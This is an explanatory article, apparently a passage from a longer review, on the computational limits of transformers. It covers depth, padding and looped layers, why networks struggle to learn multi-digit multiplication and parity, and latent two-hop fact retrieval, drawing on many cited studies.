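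The same is true of the examples that Peng and colleagues collected in January 2024, in which GPT-4 and other models of the time gave wrong answers to puzzles with only two or three facts about family relations or directions. Those models had many layers, the "tables" were tiny, and the researchers let the models reason step by step. Too few layers can hardly have caused the errors, and the theorem for one layer does not apply.

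Chen and colleagues proved that, for sufficiently long inputs, a modest increase in width cannot always replace a missing layer. For every fixed *L*, there is a task that a small decoder with *L* + 1 layers can solve, while any decoder with *L* layers needs an *Hdp* that grows as a power of the prompt length. This holds even if the feed-forward networks can compute any function. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to models that mix ordinary attention with linear attention, which takes less computation. At *L* = 2, even 4,096 linear layers after a single ordinary one are not enough to solve the task, although the bound again applies only to enormous prompts. Ye and colleagues say that the practical implications need testing.

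Both theorems concern tables that the model first sees in the prompt. If *f* were the same in every prompt, Xavier could learn it beforehand and would need nothing from Faye. Facts learned in training are like this, because the model's weights store them and every position passes through the same weights. The main constraint is then whether a layer that stores the second fact comes after the layer that finds the first, rather than how many bits attention can carry.

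## How many layers or written steps a given input needs

We cannot work out from the TC0 theorem how long an input must be before a real network runs out of layers. For the shuffled cups, the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of swaps, because a network can merge neighbouring swaps in pairs.

This example adds four more swaps to the earlier four: places 2 and 5, 1 and 3, 4 and 5, and 2 and 4. Five digits can summarize any run of swaps. The first digit is the place where the cup that started in place 1 ends up, the second digit does the same for place 2, and so on. Swapping places 1 and 2 is written 21345.

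| Stage | Summaries |
|---|---|
| Eight swaps | 21345, 13245, 12543, 42315, 15342, 32145, 12354, 14325 |
| After round 1 | 31245, 42513, 35142, 14352 |
| After round 2 | 54213, 32154 |
| After round 3 | 45231 |

To merge two summaries, we read where the first sends a cup and look up that place in the second. In round 2, for instance, 31245 sends the cup in place 1 to place 3, and the third digit of 42513 is 5, so the merged summary starts with 5. The last row puts cup A in place 4, and the cups finish in the order E C D A B, as they do when the swaps are made one by one. Both methods take seven merges, but pairing completes them in three rounds. Sixteen swaps would take four rounds, and a million would take 20.

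### What 32 or 80 layers can cover

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, built transformers that work this way for every *regular language*. A regular language is a set of strings that can be recognized by a *finite automaton*, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of states. For the cups, the states are the 120 arrangements.

The paper's design needs 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers for a string of *n* symbols, so doubling the length adds four layers. (A version that reuses the same layers in every round needs eight per round, partly because each position must compute by division whether it holds a summary to merge.) A network with 32 layers can run six rounds, which cover 64 symbols, and one with 80 layers can run 18 rounds, which cover 262,144. The paper's introduction gives limits of 107 and about 440,000 symbols, but those figures don't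 round log₂ *n* up.

For graph connectivity, the design needs 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 18 layers for a graph of *n* points, so 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers are enough for 2.1 billion. The network records whether a path of at most one step joins each pair of points, then at most two steps, then four. To double the path length, it checks every possible halfway point for every pair. The design gives each of these *n*³ combinations its own blank token after the prompt.

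The larger figure is unrealistic because of the number of blank tokens required. A graph of 128 points needs about 2.1 million, and a graph of 2.1 billion points needs about 10²⁸. A model that accepts a million tokens has room for only 99 points, which 32 layers can already handle. With this method, the token limit therefore restricts the size of the graph long before the depth of an 80-layer model does.

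### Training networks on longer lists

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. To test whether it does, Merrill and Sabharwal trained small transformers on a version of the cups task that uses the 60 rearrangements an even number of swaps can produce. At every position, the network had to name the combined effect of all the moves so far. Each network trained on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 moves. They varied the number of layers from 6 to 24 with vectors of length 512, and separately varied the vector length from 128 to 1,024 with 6 layers. For each size, they recorded the furthest position at which the best training run still had at least 95% accuracy.

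The number of layers *d* needed for length *n* roughly followed

*d* = 4.8 log₂ *n* − 15.8

By this formula, a 6-layer network can reach about 23 moves and a 24-layer network about 313. Adding width helped much less. With 6 layers, the number of moves the network could reach was about 7.2 log₂ *w* − 41.7 for vectors of length *w*, so doubling the width added only about seven moves. If that trend continued, a 6-layer network would need vectors of nearly 700 trillion numbers to reach 313 moves.

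The width formula was fitted to only four sizes, so that last figure indicates little beyond the direction of the trend. The depth results are stronger, since they cover seven depths and the fitted 4.8 layers per doubling is close to the 4 in the construction. The trained networks also did better than the construction, which guarantees only 16 symbols with 24 layers, so 64 and 262,144 are not upper limits. Extrapolated to 32 and 80 layers, the fitted formula gives about 1,000 and 1 million moves, although nobody trained networks that deep on this task.

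### Width, blank tokens, loops and written steps

Designers can give a model more computation in several ways, which differ greatly in what they add.

| What grows with input length *n* | Problems the model can solve |
|---|---|
| Width, up to any fixed power of *n* | Within TC0 |
| Blank tokens, up to any fixed power of *n* | Exactly TC0 |
| Written steps, up to a fixed multiple of log *n* | Within TC0 |
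| Blank tokens as above, and layers repeated about (log *n*)ᵈ times | Exactly TCᵈ |
| Written steps, up to any fixed power of *n* | Exactly P |

TCᵈ is like TC0, except that the circuit's depth may grow as (log *n*)ᵈ. The two rows with blank tokens come from *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025). Blank tokens help because a layer of attention compares only about *n*² pairs of positions, while a TC0 circuit may do *n*³ or more operations at once. With enough blank tokens, the network can assign one to every combination of three positions, or of any other fixed number, without adding serial steps.

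Besides tracking the cups and solving graph connectivity, a model with *d* = 1 can check whether a fixed grammar generates a string. If the grammar is instead part of the prompt, the problem is P-complete, so no power of log *n* is enough unless NC equals P. Repetition can also make up for low numerical precision. Svete and colleagues showed that padded models with constant precision are limited to AC0 without repetition but reach ACᵈ with it, where ACᵈ is TCᵈ without majority gates. Since AC1 contains NC1, these models can also track the cups when *d* = 1.

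The third row holds because a circuit can try every text the model might write. If a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens writes 20 steps on an input of a million tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts, or about *n*¹⁷. This number is polynomial in *n*, so the theorem applies, but the circuit would be too large to build. Twenty written steps may therefore help a real model a good deal. The theorem rules out only gains that take the model beyond TC0 as inputs grow without limit.

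Repeating the layers log *n* times is more powerful than writing log *n* tokens because each repetition returns more information to the first layer. A written step returns a single token, while a repetition returns the whole vector at every position. One repetition can therefore reduce 1,000 swaps to 500 summaries and pass them all to the next.

A model that writes out intermediate arrangements can still use its layers to process several swaps per written step. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, 32 layers can merge the last written arrangement with the next 63 swaps, so 1,000 swaps take 16 written steps, ignoring the few layers needed to find the right part of the list. Removing four layers roughly doubles the number of steps, to 33 with 28 layers and 67 with 24.

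*Looped Transformers*, a survey by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), describes a comparison between a language model that runs 12 layers twice and one with 24 different layers, both trained on 250 billion tokens. The looped model scored higher on mathematical word problems, 34.3 against 29.3, but was worse at predicting text. Both models had the same depth, so the comparison shows the effect of sharing weights, not of adding steps. The theorems require the number of repetitions to keep growing with the input, eventually past any number used in training. As Le and colleagues point out, a model that improves with more loops has shown that it can benefit from such extra repetitions only if it ran more loops than in training.

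### One long chain or many short ones

A model can use the same number of written tokens on one long chain of thought or on many short ones followed by a vote on the answer. When each step depends on the last, the short chains can't replace the long one. Suppose each box holds a slip naming the next box, and the answer is 1,000 slips from box 1. Ten people who each follow 100 slips from box 1 all stop at the same box, while one person who follows 1,000 reaches the answer. The same limit holds in theory for chains of about log *n* steps. Even polynomially many of them stay within TC0, because a circuit can run them in parallel and count the votes.

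Short chains are better when a problem consists of separate attempts that are easy to check, such as trying codes on a lock. They also give errors less chance to build up. If each step has a 1% chance of error and no errors are corrected, a chain of 1,000 steps is right about 0.004% of the time. With a 0.01% chance of error per step, it is right about 90% of the time. A long chain is therefore worth using only if single steps are very reliable or the model can find and correct its mistakes.

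### Shortcuts that fail on longer inputs

Some automata need even less depth than pairing requires. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), Liu, Ash and colleagues use *shortcut* to mean any solution with far fewer layers than the automaton has steps. They proved that every automaton has a shortcut whose depth grows with log *n*, and that many have one of constant depth.

Two simple machines show how constant depth can be enough. Whether a light is on depends only on the latest "on" or "off" command, so one attention head can look that command up. The position of a dial that turns one notch at a time depends only on the total number of turns, so the network can count them. Networks of constant depth can handle any automaton that breaks down into a fixed number of parts like these. An automaton that tracks four shuffled cups breaks down this way, but one that tracks five does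 not.

Liu, Ash and colleagues found that ordinary training can produce shortcuts, but that these are brittle on inputs unlike the training data. Suppose a network decides whether a string has an odd number of 1s by counting them and then mapping the count to "odd" or "even". If no training string had more than 40 ones, the network was never trained to map a count of 41. A step-by-step method avoids this problem because it flips between the same two states at each 1, however long the string is.

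Attention can also become less exact as the input grows. If the right token scores 10 points higher than every other, it gets about 22,000 times the weight of any one of them. That is 96% of the total weight among 1,000 other tokens but only 18% among 100,000, so a lookup that worked on shorter inputs in training now draws mostly on the wrong tokens.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) reports this kind of failure on brackets nested at most four deep, which a small automaton can track. No network trained only on lengths up to 32 stayed accurate all the way to 256, in any of 27 combinations of model size and method of marking positions. Depth was not the obstacle, because four-layer networks learned the task at every length up to 256 when they trained on that length.

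### Seven theories against trained models

The bracket task was one of 19 that Altabaa and colleagues used to compare seven theories of what transformers can do. They worked out which tasks are easy or hard under each theory, then ran three kinds of test. In the first, they trained four-layer networks on up to 65,536 examples at a fixed input size. In the second, they trained networks on short inputs and tested them on inputs up to eight times longer. In the third, they gave the tasks to five large language models with reasoning turned off.

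The TC0 theory classes 17 of the 19 tasks as easy, and small networks learned only 8 of those 17. The most accurate theory was C-RASP, a simple programming language in which the only way to move information between positions is to count the earlier positions that meet some condition. Its scores look less impressive beside a rule that calls every task hard:

| Basis for the prediction | Fixed size (of 19) | Longer inputs (of 16) | Language models (of 17) |
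|---|---|---|---|
| TC0 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Every task is hard | 11 | 10 | 15 |

These scores are consistent with the TC0 theorem, which only sets an upper limit on what a network can compute. But they show that the limit is little help in predicting which of the permitted tasks a network will learn.

Even when a theory correctly predicts a failure, its explanation can be wrong. Several of the theories class parity, the odd-or-even task, as impossible for transformers. The small networks did fail at it, but on strings of only eight bits, of which there are just 256. With 65,536 training examples, their accuracy on the training data was between 50% and 59%. Limits on expressivity don't explain a failure at that size, and Altabaa and colleagues attribute it to training. The TC0 theory also correctly predicted that the networks would fail at graph connectivity, but they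 already failed on graphs of eight points, which a theorem about ever-larger graphs doesn't cover.

Other failures also suggest a problem with learning. The networks learned to tell whether a graph contained a particular edge when they received feedback on every edge, but not when their only feedback was the final answer. A task called *k*-hop induction requires chained lookups, as do questions that link two facts. The networks learned to make one lookup, learned two in a row only at the smallest size, and never learned three. Five of the seven theories class all three versions of the task as easy.

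A "hard" grade in these tests partly reflects the amount of training data. Merrill and Sabharwal used about 1,500 times as many training sequences, and performance on some of Altabaa and colleagues' tasks was still improving with more data when the experiment stopped. The language models failed to find the majority in long lists of bits, a task the small networks learned easily. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at every size up to 128, though binary addition was among the exceptions. The extra steps clearly helped, but many of these tasks are in TC0, so this doesn't show that a single pass had too few layers for them.

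### A claimed limit of 19 to 31 steps

A doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), makes a much stronger claim. Guo argues that written reasoning collapses beyond a depth fixed by the architecture, and that no amount of fine-tuning, or further training on a task, can move this limit much. The proposed limit is

2.74 × ln *L* × √(ln *d*)

for *L* layers and vectors of length *d*. For Llama-2 7B, with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, it comes to 27.4.

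To support this, Guo gave twelve open models additions, logical proofs and grid-navigation problems of increasing length, with worked examples in the prompt, and estimated the number of steps at which accuracy collapsed. The estimates ranged from 19 to 30 and correlated with the formula's predictions at 0.81 to 0.91, depending on the task. The best evidence for an effect of architecture is that four models with the same number of layers and the same width, but different training, had estimates within one step of each other on every task.

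However, the additions had 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 digits, and the estimates for all twelve models fall between 16 and 32, so an estimate of 27 shows little more than that accuracy dropped somewhere in that range. The thesis also defines depth as the number of written steps multiplied by the number of layers, which gives a single step of a 32-layer model a depth of 32, already above its estimated limit of 27. The experiments measured digits, proof steps and path lengths, not depth in this sense. Guo's theoretical bound is proportional to the number of layers, but the formula that fits the data grows only with the logarithm of that number, so the fit does not confirm the bound.

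The evidence on fine-tuning is even weaker. The proof depends on assumptions about how errors grow as they pass through attention. In the experiment, a model trained on 5,000 worked solutions gained 3.2 percentage points beyond the limit. Guo calculates that the bound at a depth of 40 allowed a gain of about 68 points, so almost any result would have been consistent with it.

A general limit of this kind is also hard to reconcile with the proofs that a fixed-depth transformer can carry out any polynomial-time procedure if it writes enough steps. Long addition is one of the simplest such procedures, and some setting of the weights performs it correctly far beyond 31 digits. In Guo's measurements, these twelve models became unreliable on longer problems, and the deeper and wider ones generally stayed reliable up to greater lengths. But deeper and wider models are usually better in other ways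 too, and twelve models are too few to separate the effects.

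## Why networks fail to learn multi-digit multiplication

Multiplication is in TC0, as mentioned earlier, so it doesn't need many layers, even though schoolchildren do long multiplication one step at a time. A circuit can multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other at the same time, then add the results with the constant-depth adder from the proof of the TC0 limit. Even multiplying *n* numbers together takes only constant depth, although the obvious method multiplies them in pairs over log₂ *n* rounds. Hesse, Allender and Barrington proved this in 2002, along with the matching result for division, which they restated in *Corrigendum to “Uniform constant-depth threshold circuits for division and iterated multiplication”* (2014). Their method finds each number's remainders when divided by many small primes. For each prime, a lookup table can turn nonzero remainders into exponents,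 so that multiplying becomes adding.

The circuit does need majority gates. Lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science (2015) show that any circuit for multiplication can also compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s in a string is odd or even. AC0 circuits can't compute parity. To find the parity of 1011, for instance, we can multiply it by 1111. In decimal, the product is 1,123,221, and its middle digit, 3, is the number of 1s in 1011. A transformer with constant precision therefore can't multiply numbers of every length, but that limit doesn't explain why models fail on numbers of four or five digits.

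### Which digits are hard

Number the columns from the right, starting at 0, and let *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ be the digits of the two numbers. For each column *k*:

- sum of products: *s*ₖ = the sum of *a*ᵢ × *b*ⱼ over all pairs with *i* + *j* = *k*
- total: *t*ₖ = *s*ₖ + *r*ₖ₋₁, where *r*ₖ₋₁ is the carry from the column to the right (0 for the first column)
- digit of the answer: *c*ₖ = the last digit of *t*ₖ
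- carry to the next column: *r*ₖ = *t*ₖ / 10, rounded down

For 4,729 × 6,358 this gives:

| Column | Products | Sum | Carry in | Total | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9×8 | 72 | 0 | 72 | 2 |
| 1 | 9×5, 2×8 | 61 | 7 | 68 | 8 |
| 2 | 9×3, 2×5, 7×8 | 93 | 6 | 99 | 9 |
| 3 | 9×6, 2×3, 7×5, 4×8 | 127 | 9 | 136 | 6 |
| 4 | 2×6, 7×3, 4×5 | 53 | 13 | 66 | 6 |
| 5 | 7×6, 4×3 | 54 | 6 | 60 | 0 |
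| 6 | 4×6 | 24 | 6 | 30 | 0 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The product of 4,729 and 6,358 is 30,066,982. Its last digit depends on only two input digits. Its first digit formally depends on all eight, but a rough estimate, such as 4,700 × 6,400 ≈ 30 million, usually gets it right. The middle digits have no such shortcut. Counting columns from 0 at the right, column 3 uses all eight input digits directly, and column 4 depends on 13 of the 16 digit products once carries are included. Changing 6,358 to 6,359 changes the digit in column 4 from 6 to 7, even though none of the products in that column involves the changed digit.

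### "Faith and Fate"

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) make the best-known argument that these failures reveal a basic limitation. They found that ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit products right and GPT-4 got 59%, and that both got almost none of the larger ones. In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 100 products of each size. It got 97% right with two-digit numbers, 60% with three digits, 6% with four and none with five.

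Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million products of small numbers to test whether the models had failed only for lack of training. It became nearly perfect on new products of the same sizes but failed on larger ones. Training it to write out the steps of long multiplication had the same result. Continuing the training for 60 passes through the data, which cost $50,000, did not improve its results on the larger sizes.

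Dziri and colleagues offered two explanations. The first was that the models matched patterns instead of following a general method. The researchers broke each product into single-digit steps and checked how often the chain of steps behind each intermediate result had appeared in training. These chains had appeared more often for products the model got right. When the model correctly answered four-digit by two-digit products, a size it hadn't trained on, 82.3% of its written solutions contained at least one error, so the steps in those solutions had not produced the answer.

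The second explanation was that errors compound. Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability ε, and that a later step recovers from an earlier mistake with probability at most *c*. Dziri and colleagues proved that accuracy on a long chain then approaches a limit of at most

*c* / (*c* + ε)

"Faith and Fate" proves an upper limit on a model's accuracy as the number of steps grows. The limit is *c*/(*c* + ε), where ε is the chance of an error at each step and *c* is the chance of returning to a correct result after an error. The paper assumes that *c* is tiny because it counts only recovery by luck. If ε is 1% and *c* is 0.01%, the limit is about 1%. But if a model checks its work and catches mistakes, *c* can be much larger, and at 9% it raises the limit to 90%. The proof therefore gives little reason for pessimism about models that can correct themselves.

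Dziri and colleagues noted that transformers can express all of their tasks, and asked whether models were likely to solve them in practice. They did not attribute the failures to the TC0 limit. They argued that step-by-step instructions could not overcome the difficulty, but later results contradict this. In *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test that the developer sanand0 updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right, multiplying numbers of up to nine digits. The models were free to write out steps. In May 2025, no model solved the nine-digit problem. The test has only seven different problems, each asked five times, so a perfect score doesn't show that these models never make mistakes.

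Models can also learn to multiply by writing out steps even if few of their training examples include them. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes models trained on data in which only 10% or 25% of the examples included the steps and the rest gave just the answer. After this training, the models' most likely responses were almost always wrong. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers then raised accuracy to 100%, probably by making the models write out the steps every time. The steps must still be small enough for the network to compute. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Kasliwal (2026) found that a small network computed the single-digit products correctly but failed when one written step had to add as many as nine numbers at once.

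The finding that networks fail on numbers longer than those in training has held up better. *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains this failure more specifically. When adding numbers, the same rule applies in every column. A network that marks each digit's position relative to the others can therefore use the rule in columns it has never seen. In multiplication, the rule changes as the numbers get longer, because the middle columns contain more products.

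If the network marks absolute positions instead, even addition fails on longer numbers. Xu and colleagues argue that a network trained on four-digit additions learns to ignore any digits beyond the last four, so it answers 91,234 + 15,678 with 6,912, the sum of 1,234 and 5,678. In both cases, the network fails because its training data does not cover the longer numbers, which adding layers would not change.

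### Recent models without written steps or tools

Newer models are also much better at multiplying when they have to answer at once. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave 13 models 1,000 products of two four-digit numbers. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and told the model to give only the answer. The scores included:

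| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31.5% |

GPT-4's 6% score at this size was therefore not a limit on transformers in general. The exact scores are less certain. The researchers couldn't force the two GPT models to begin with the answer, so they discarded responses that showed any working, which may have left easier problems. Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3% through a commercial service but 90.6% when the researchers ran it themselves, and 0% without the solved examples. Most of the models solved over 90% of three-digit products. Baherwani and colleagues describe five-digit products as beyond frontier models that answer immediately.

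Depth does not easily explain the large differences between these models. Qwen3-235B has 94 layers and got about 30% of the products wrong, yet a two-layer network can learn to get them all right.

### A two-layer network that multiplies

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, about a thousandth of all possible pairs. They wrote every number with its lowest digit first. A two-layer network trained only on questions and answers got about 81% of individual digits right but less than 1% of whole answers, and a 12-layer network did no better.

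Another two-layer network, with four attention heads, first trained on examples that showed the steps of long multiplication. For 12 × 34, the steps would be 48, then 360, then a running sum of 408. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the written steps, until only the question and the answer remained. The network then solved 1,000 test problems with 100% accuracy without writing any steps. Two layers are enough for this task, so the 12-layer network must have failed because of how it learned.

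Bai and colleagues then examined how the successful network worked. In the first layer, each head attends to one digit from each number, so the vector at that position stores information about the product of those two digits. In the second layer, heads collect the stored products needed for the next digit of the answer.

For example, to compute the digit in column 2 of 4,729 × 6,358, the network stores information about 7×8 at the position of the 8 in the second number, and about 2×5 and 9×3 at the position of the 3. It also needs the carry, which depends mostly on 2×8 and 9×5, and it stores those products at the position of the first digit of the answer. The network therefore does most of the multiplying in parallel and in advance, much as a TC0 circuit does.

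A head can store a pair of digits because its output is a weighted sum of the vectors for the two digits. If the weights and vectors are suitable, each of the 100 possible pairs gives a different sum, and later parts of the network can compute the product from it. The network's final layer arranges the digits 0 to 9 at the corners of a prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. Bai and colleagues found no clear pattern of this kind in the network that failed.

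The failed network learned the digits in columns 0, 1 and 7 first, then column 2, but never columns 3 to 6. All the remaining error came from those columns, yet it stopped falling. The researchers changed single input digits and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. The failed network's middle digits did not respond properly to some of the input digits they depend on.

To repair this, the researchers added a second training target. For each digit of the answer, the network also had to predict the column total *t*ₖ, such as 136 for column 3. The new training loss was

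ordinary loss + λ × average of (predicted total − *t*ₖ)²

where λ sets how much the second target counts. With this change, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without ever seeing written steps.

Training the network to predict the total likely helps in part because the loss shrinks as the estimate gets closer. If the total is 136, an estimate of 134 is nearly right, so the network can improve it gradually. The ordinary loss depends only on the last digit, so when the network predicts 4 instead of 6, the loss is no lower for having nearly the right total. However, the researchers had to know the right intermediate values beforehand. Their result shows that ordinary training missed a solution that the network could express, but it doesn't provide a general way to find such solutions.

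### Spaces, digit order and easy examples

Whether a network learns multiplication can depend on how the digits are written. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer network with 4.8 million parameters on a million products of numbers with up to four digits. It got 1% of answers right in the usual format and 89% with a space between every two digits.

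A space is the same in every example, so it contains no intermediate result that the network could read back. Like the blank tokens discussed earlier, the spaces let the network do more work in parallel but add no serial steps. Since they still helped this much, the network must already have had enough depth.

Satariyan and colleagues suggest that each space gives the network a position used only to predict the next digit. Without spaces, the same vector has to represent one digit while predicting the next. They found that the vectors at the spaces record the carry as an angle on a ring. When they replaced one of these vectors with one from a product that had a different carry, the answer digit changed to match in up to 84% of cases for column 3. Most of the trained network's remaining errors were off by one, which would follow from small errors in reading the angle.

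The researchers trained three networks on text with spaces, which scored 89%, 80% and 78%, but only one on text without spaces, which scored 1%. They also didn't test other separators or put spaces in only part of the text, so their explanation for the benefit is a guess. But the gap between 78% and 1% is probably too large to be due to chance.

The order of the digits matters too, because a network that writes its answer digit by digit makes a fresh pass for each one. If it writes the lowest digit first, it can use each digit to work out the next carry. Suppose it estimates the total in column 3 as about 134 and has already written 6 as that column's digit. The total must then be 136 and the carry 13. In the usual order, the network has to write the highest digit before it has any of the lower digits to use.

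Qiu and colleagues combined this reversed order with two other changes. They used more layers, and they added easy examples in which the second number had only one nonzero digit. For products of two five-digit numbers, the results were:

| Changes to the basic one-layer network | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| Reversed digits | 0.0% |
| More layers | 1.6% |
| More layers and reversed digits | 8.7% |
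| More layers and easy examples | 64.9% |
| All three | 99.9% |

More layers were necessary in these experiments but not sufficient. With reversed digits, accuracy rose from 0% with one layer to 33.6% with two, 97.4% with four and 99.9% with 12. With digits in the usual order, 12 layers reached only 79.1%. Each network trained on 128,000 examples, so the extra layers may have helped partly by making a solution easier to find in a short training run.

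*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, attributes 99.9% accuracy to depth and reversed digits alone. Its figures match those from the 2024 runs that also used easy examples, so the paper is weak evidence that the examples were unnecessary.

### Parity and sensitivity

Parity is a simpler case of the same gap between what transformers can express and what they learn. A TC0 circuit can compute parity by counting the 1s, but Altabaa and colleagues' small networks failed even on eight-bit inputs.

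*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains the difficulty in terms of *sensitivity*, the number of single-bit changes to an input that would change the output. Changing any bit changes the parity, so parity has a sensitivity of 101 on every 101-bit string. For majority, changing one bit of such a string can change the output only when the counts of ones and zeros differ by one, so the average sensitivity is about 8.

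Hahn and Rofin start from the fact that attention takes averages. In a string of *n* bits, changing one bit shifts an evenly weighted average by only about 1/*n*. To compute parity, the network must magnify this shift enough to reverse the answer, whichever bit changes. But this also magnifies the effect of small changes in the network's own weights, so a slight adjustment to them can make many answers wrong. The weights that compute parity therefore lie in what Hahn and Rofin call very steep minima, which are narrow regions of low error. Training changes the weights in steps and can easily miss or leave such a region.

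The theory predicts that the minima of the training loss get steeper as the strings get longer. When Hahn and Rofin trained networks on strings of increasing length, the minima got steeper for parity but did not change significantly for majority. Details of the architecture can also make a large difference. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites work by Chiang and Cholak in which layer normalization, which rescales the vectors inside the network, strongly affected whether transformers learned sensitive functions.

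Written steps avoid the problem, because each update of the running parity depends on only two bits.

Sensitivity may also help explain why networks learn the middle digits of a product last. Changing almost any input digit changes the total in a middle column, and usually the last digit of that total, while the first digit of the answer often stays the same. But four-digit multiplication has only eight input digits, and the theory is mainly about what happens as inputs grow. Also, adding spaces or a second training target turned almost complete failure into high accuracy without changing how sensitive the product is to the input digits. Sensitivity is therefore at most part of the reason ordinary training fails on multiplication.

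## Answering two-hop questions without writing down the first hop

Combining two remembered facts looks much easier than long multiplication. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to recall that John Lennon performed the song, then that Lennon's wife was Yoko Ono. Lennon is the *bridge entity*, the unstated item that links the two facts. If the model writes "John Lennon" first, it answers two easy questions in a row. If it answers at once, it has to do both lookups inside one forward pass, without writing down the first result. Researchers call this *latent reasoning*.

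In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues asked GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and found that the models often knew both facts but missed the combination. They named this the *compositionality gap*. As a fraction, it is

gap = (both facts right, combined answer wrong) / (both facts right)

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap for newer models, meaning the share of questions a model missed despite knowing both facts. They used four tasks, such as going from a book to its author's year of birth. The gap fell from 72% for a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 39% for one with 405 billion. The largest model did no better than the 70-billion-parameter one, although it has 126 layers instead of 80. Written reasoning helped more than size did. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, an OpenAI model of the same generation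 that reasons in writing before answering.

### From "Imagine" to Yoko Ono, layer by layer

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked inside six open models to find the layer at which each lookup finishes. They copied the vector at the word "Imagine" out of one layer and placed it in a different prompt, a list of names that each came with a short description. If the model went on to describe John Lennon, the vector already encoded him. They did the same at the last word of the question, "is", to find where Yoko Ono first appeared. For questions like this one, the average layers in the two Llama 3 models were:

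| Model | Final answer | Bridge entity appears at "Imagine" | Correct answer appears at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, 32 layers | Right | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| 8B, 32 layers | Wrong | 11.9 | 17.2 |
| 70B, 80 layers | Right | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| 70B, 80 layers | Wrong | 29.2 | 35.9 |

In the wrong cases, the model knew both facts when asked about them separately. The averages cover only the cases where the method found the entity at all. (It sometimes found the correct answer inside a model that went on to write something else.)

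The order matters because a model seems to store each fact mainly in a few neighbouring layers. Suppose the fact about Lennon's wife is stored in layers 10 to 15 of a 32-layer model. A direct question names Lennon, so his name is available from the first layer. In the two-hop question, the model identifies Lennon only partway through its layers. If it does so at layer 9, the next few layers can supply Ono. If it does so at layer 17, the layers that hold the fact have already run, and the model can answer only if it has a second copy of the fact in later layers.

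To test this explanation, Biran and colleagues took a vector from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier one and let the forward pass continue, so that some layers ran twice. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the word. However, they counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some of the corrections were probably luck. Rerunning layers also gives the model both extra depth and another chance to retrieve the stored fact, and the experiment can't separate these two effects.

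The timing measurements only partly support the explanation. In two of the six models, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in wrong cases than in right ones. In the 70B model, Biran and colleagues found the bridge entity at "Imagine" in 57% of wrong cases, compared with 63% of right ones. So the model had often identified Lennon even when its answer was wrong, and the second lookup looks like the weaker step.

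### Right answers without two hops

A model can also answer a two-hop question correctly without combining the two facts. Scarlett Johansson was born in 1984, when the United States hosted the Summer Olympics. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year she was born might answer correctly only because her name and "United States" often appear together in its training data. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) checked Press and colleagues' celebrity questions against a public training corpus and found that, for 85% of them, the person and the answer appeared together in at least one document.

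Yang and colleagues then built a set of 7,232 questions for which they found no such document among 4.8 billion. They also dropped any question that a model could answer without being told whom it was about. Models scored about a third as high on this set as on similar questions built without these precautions. GPT-4o combined 7.6% of the pairs of facts it could recall when it had to answer directly, and 92.8% when it could write out the steps.

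The 7.6% mostly reflects questions whose bridge entity is a year, which make up 6,975 of the 7,232. GPT-4o scored 5.7% on those. It scored 84.5% on the 166 questions whose bridge entity is a country, such as those asking for the national anthem of the country where a university is located. The difference is far too large to be chance. Both kinds of question require two lookups in the same network, so a shortage of layers does not easily explain the gap. Yang and colleagues suggest that facts about countries appear together, or already combined, more often in training data.

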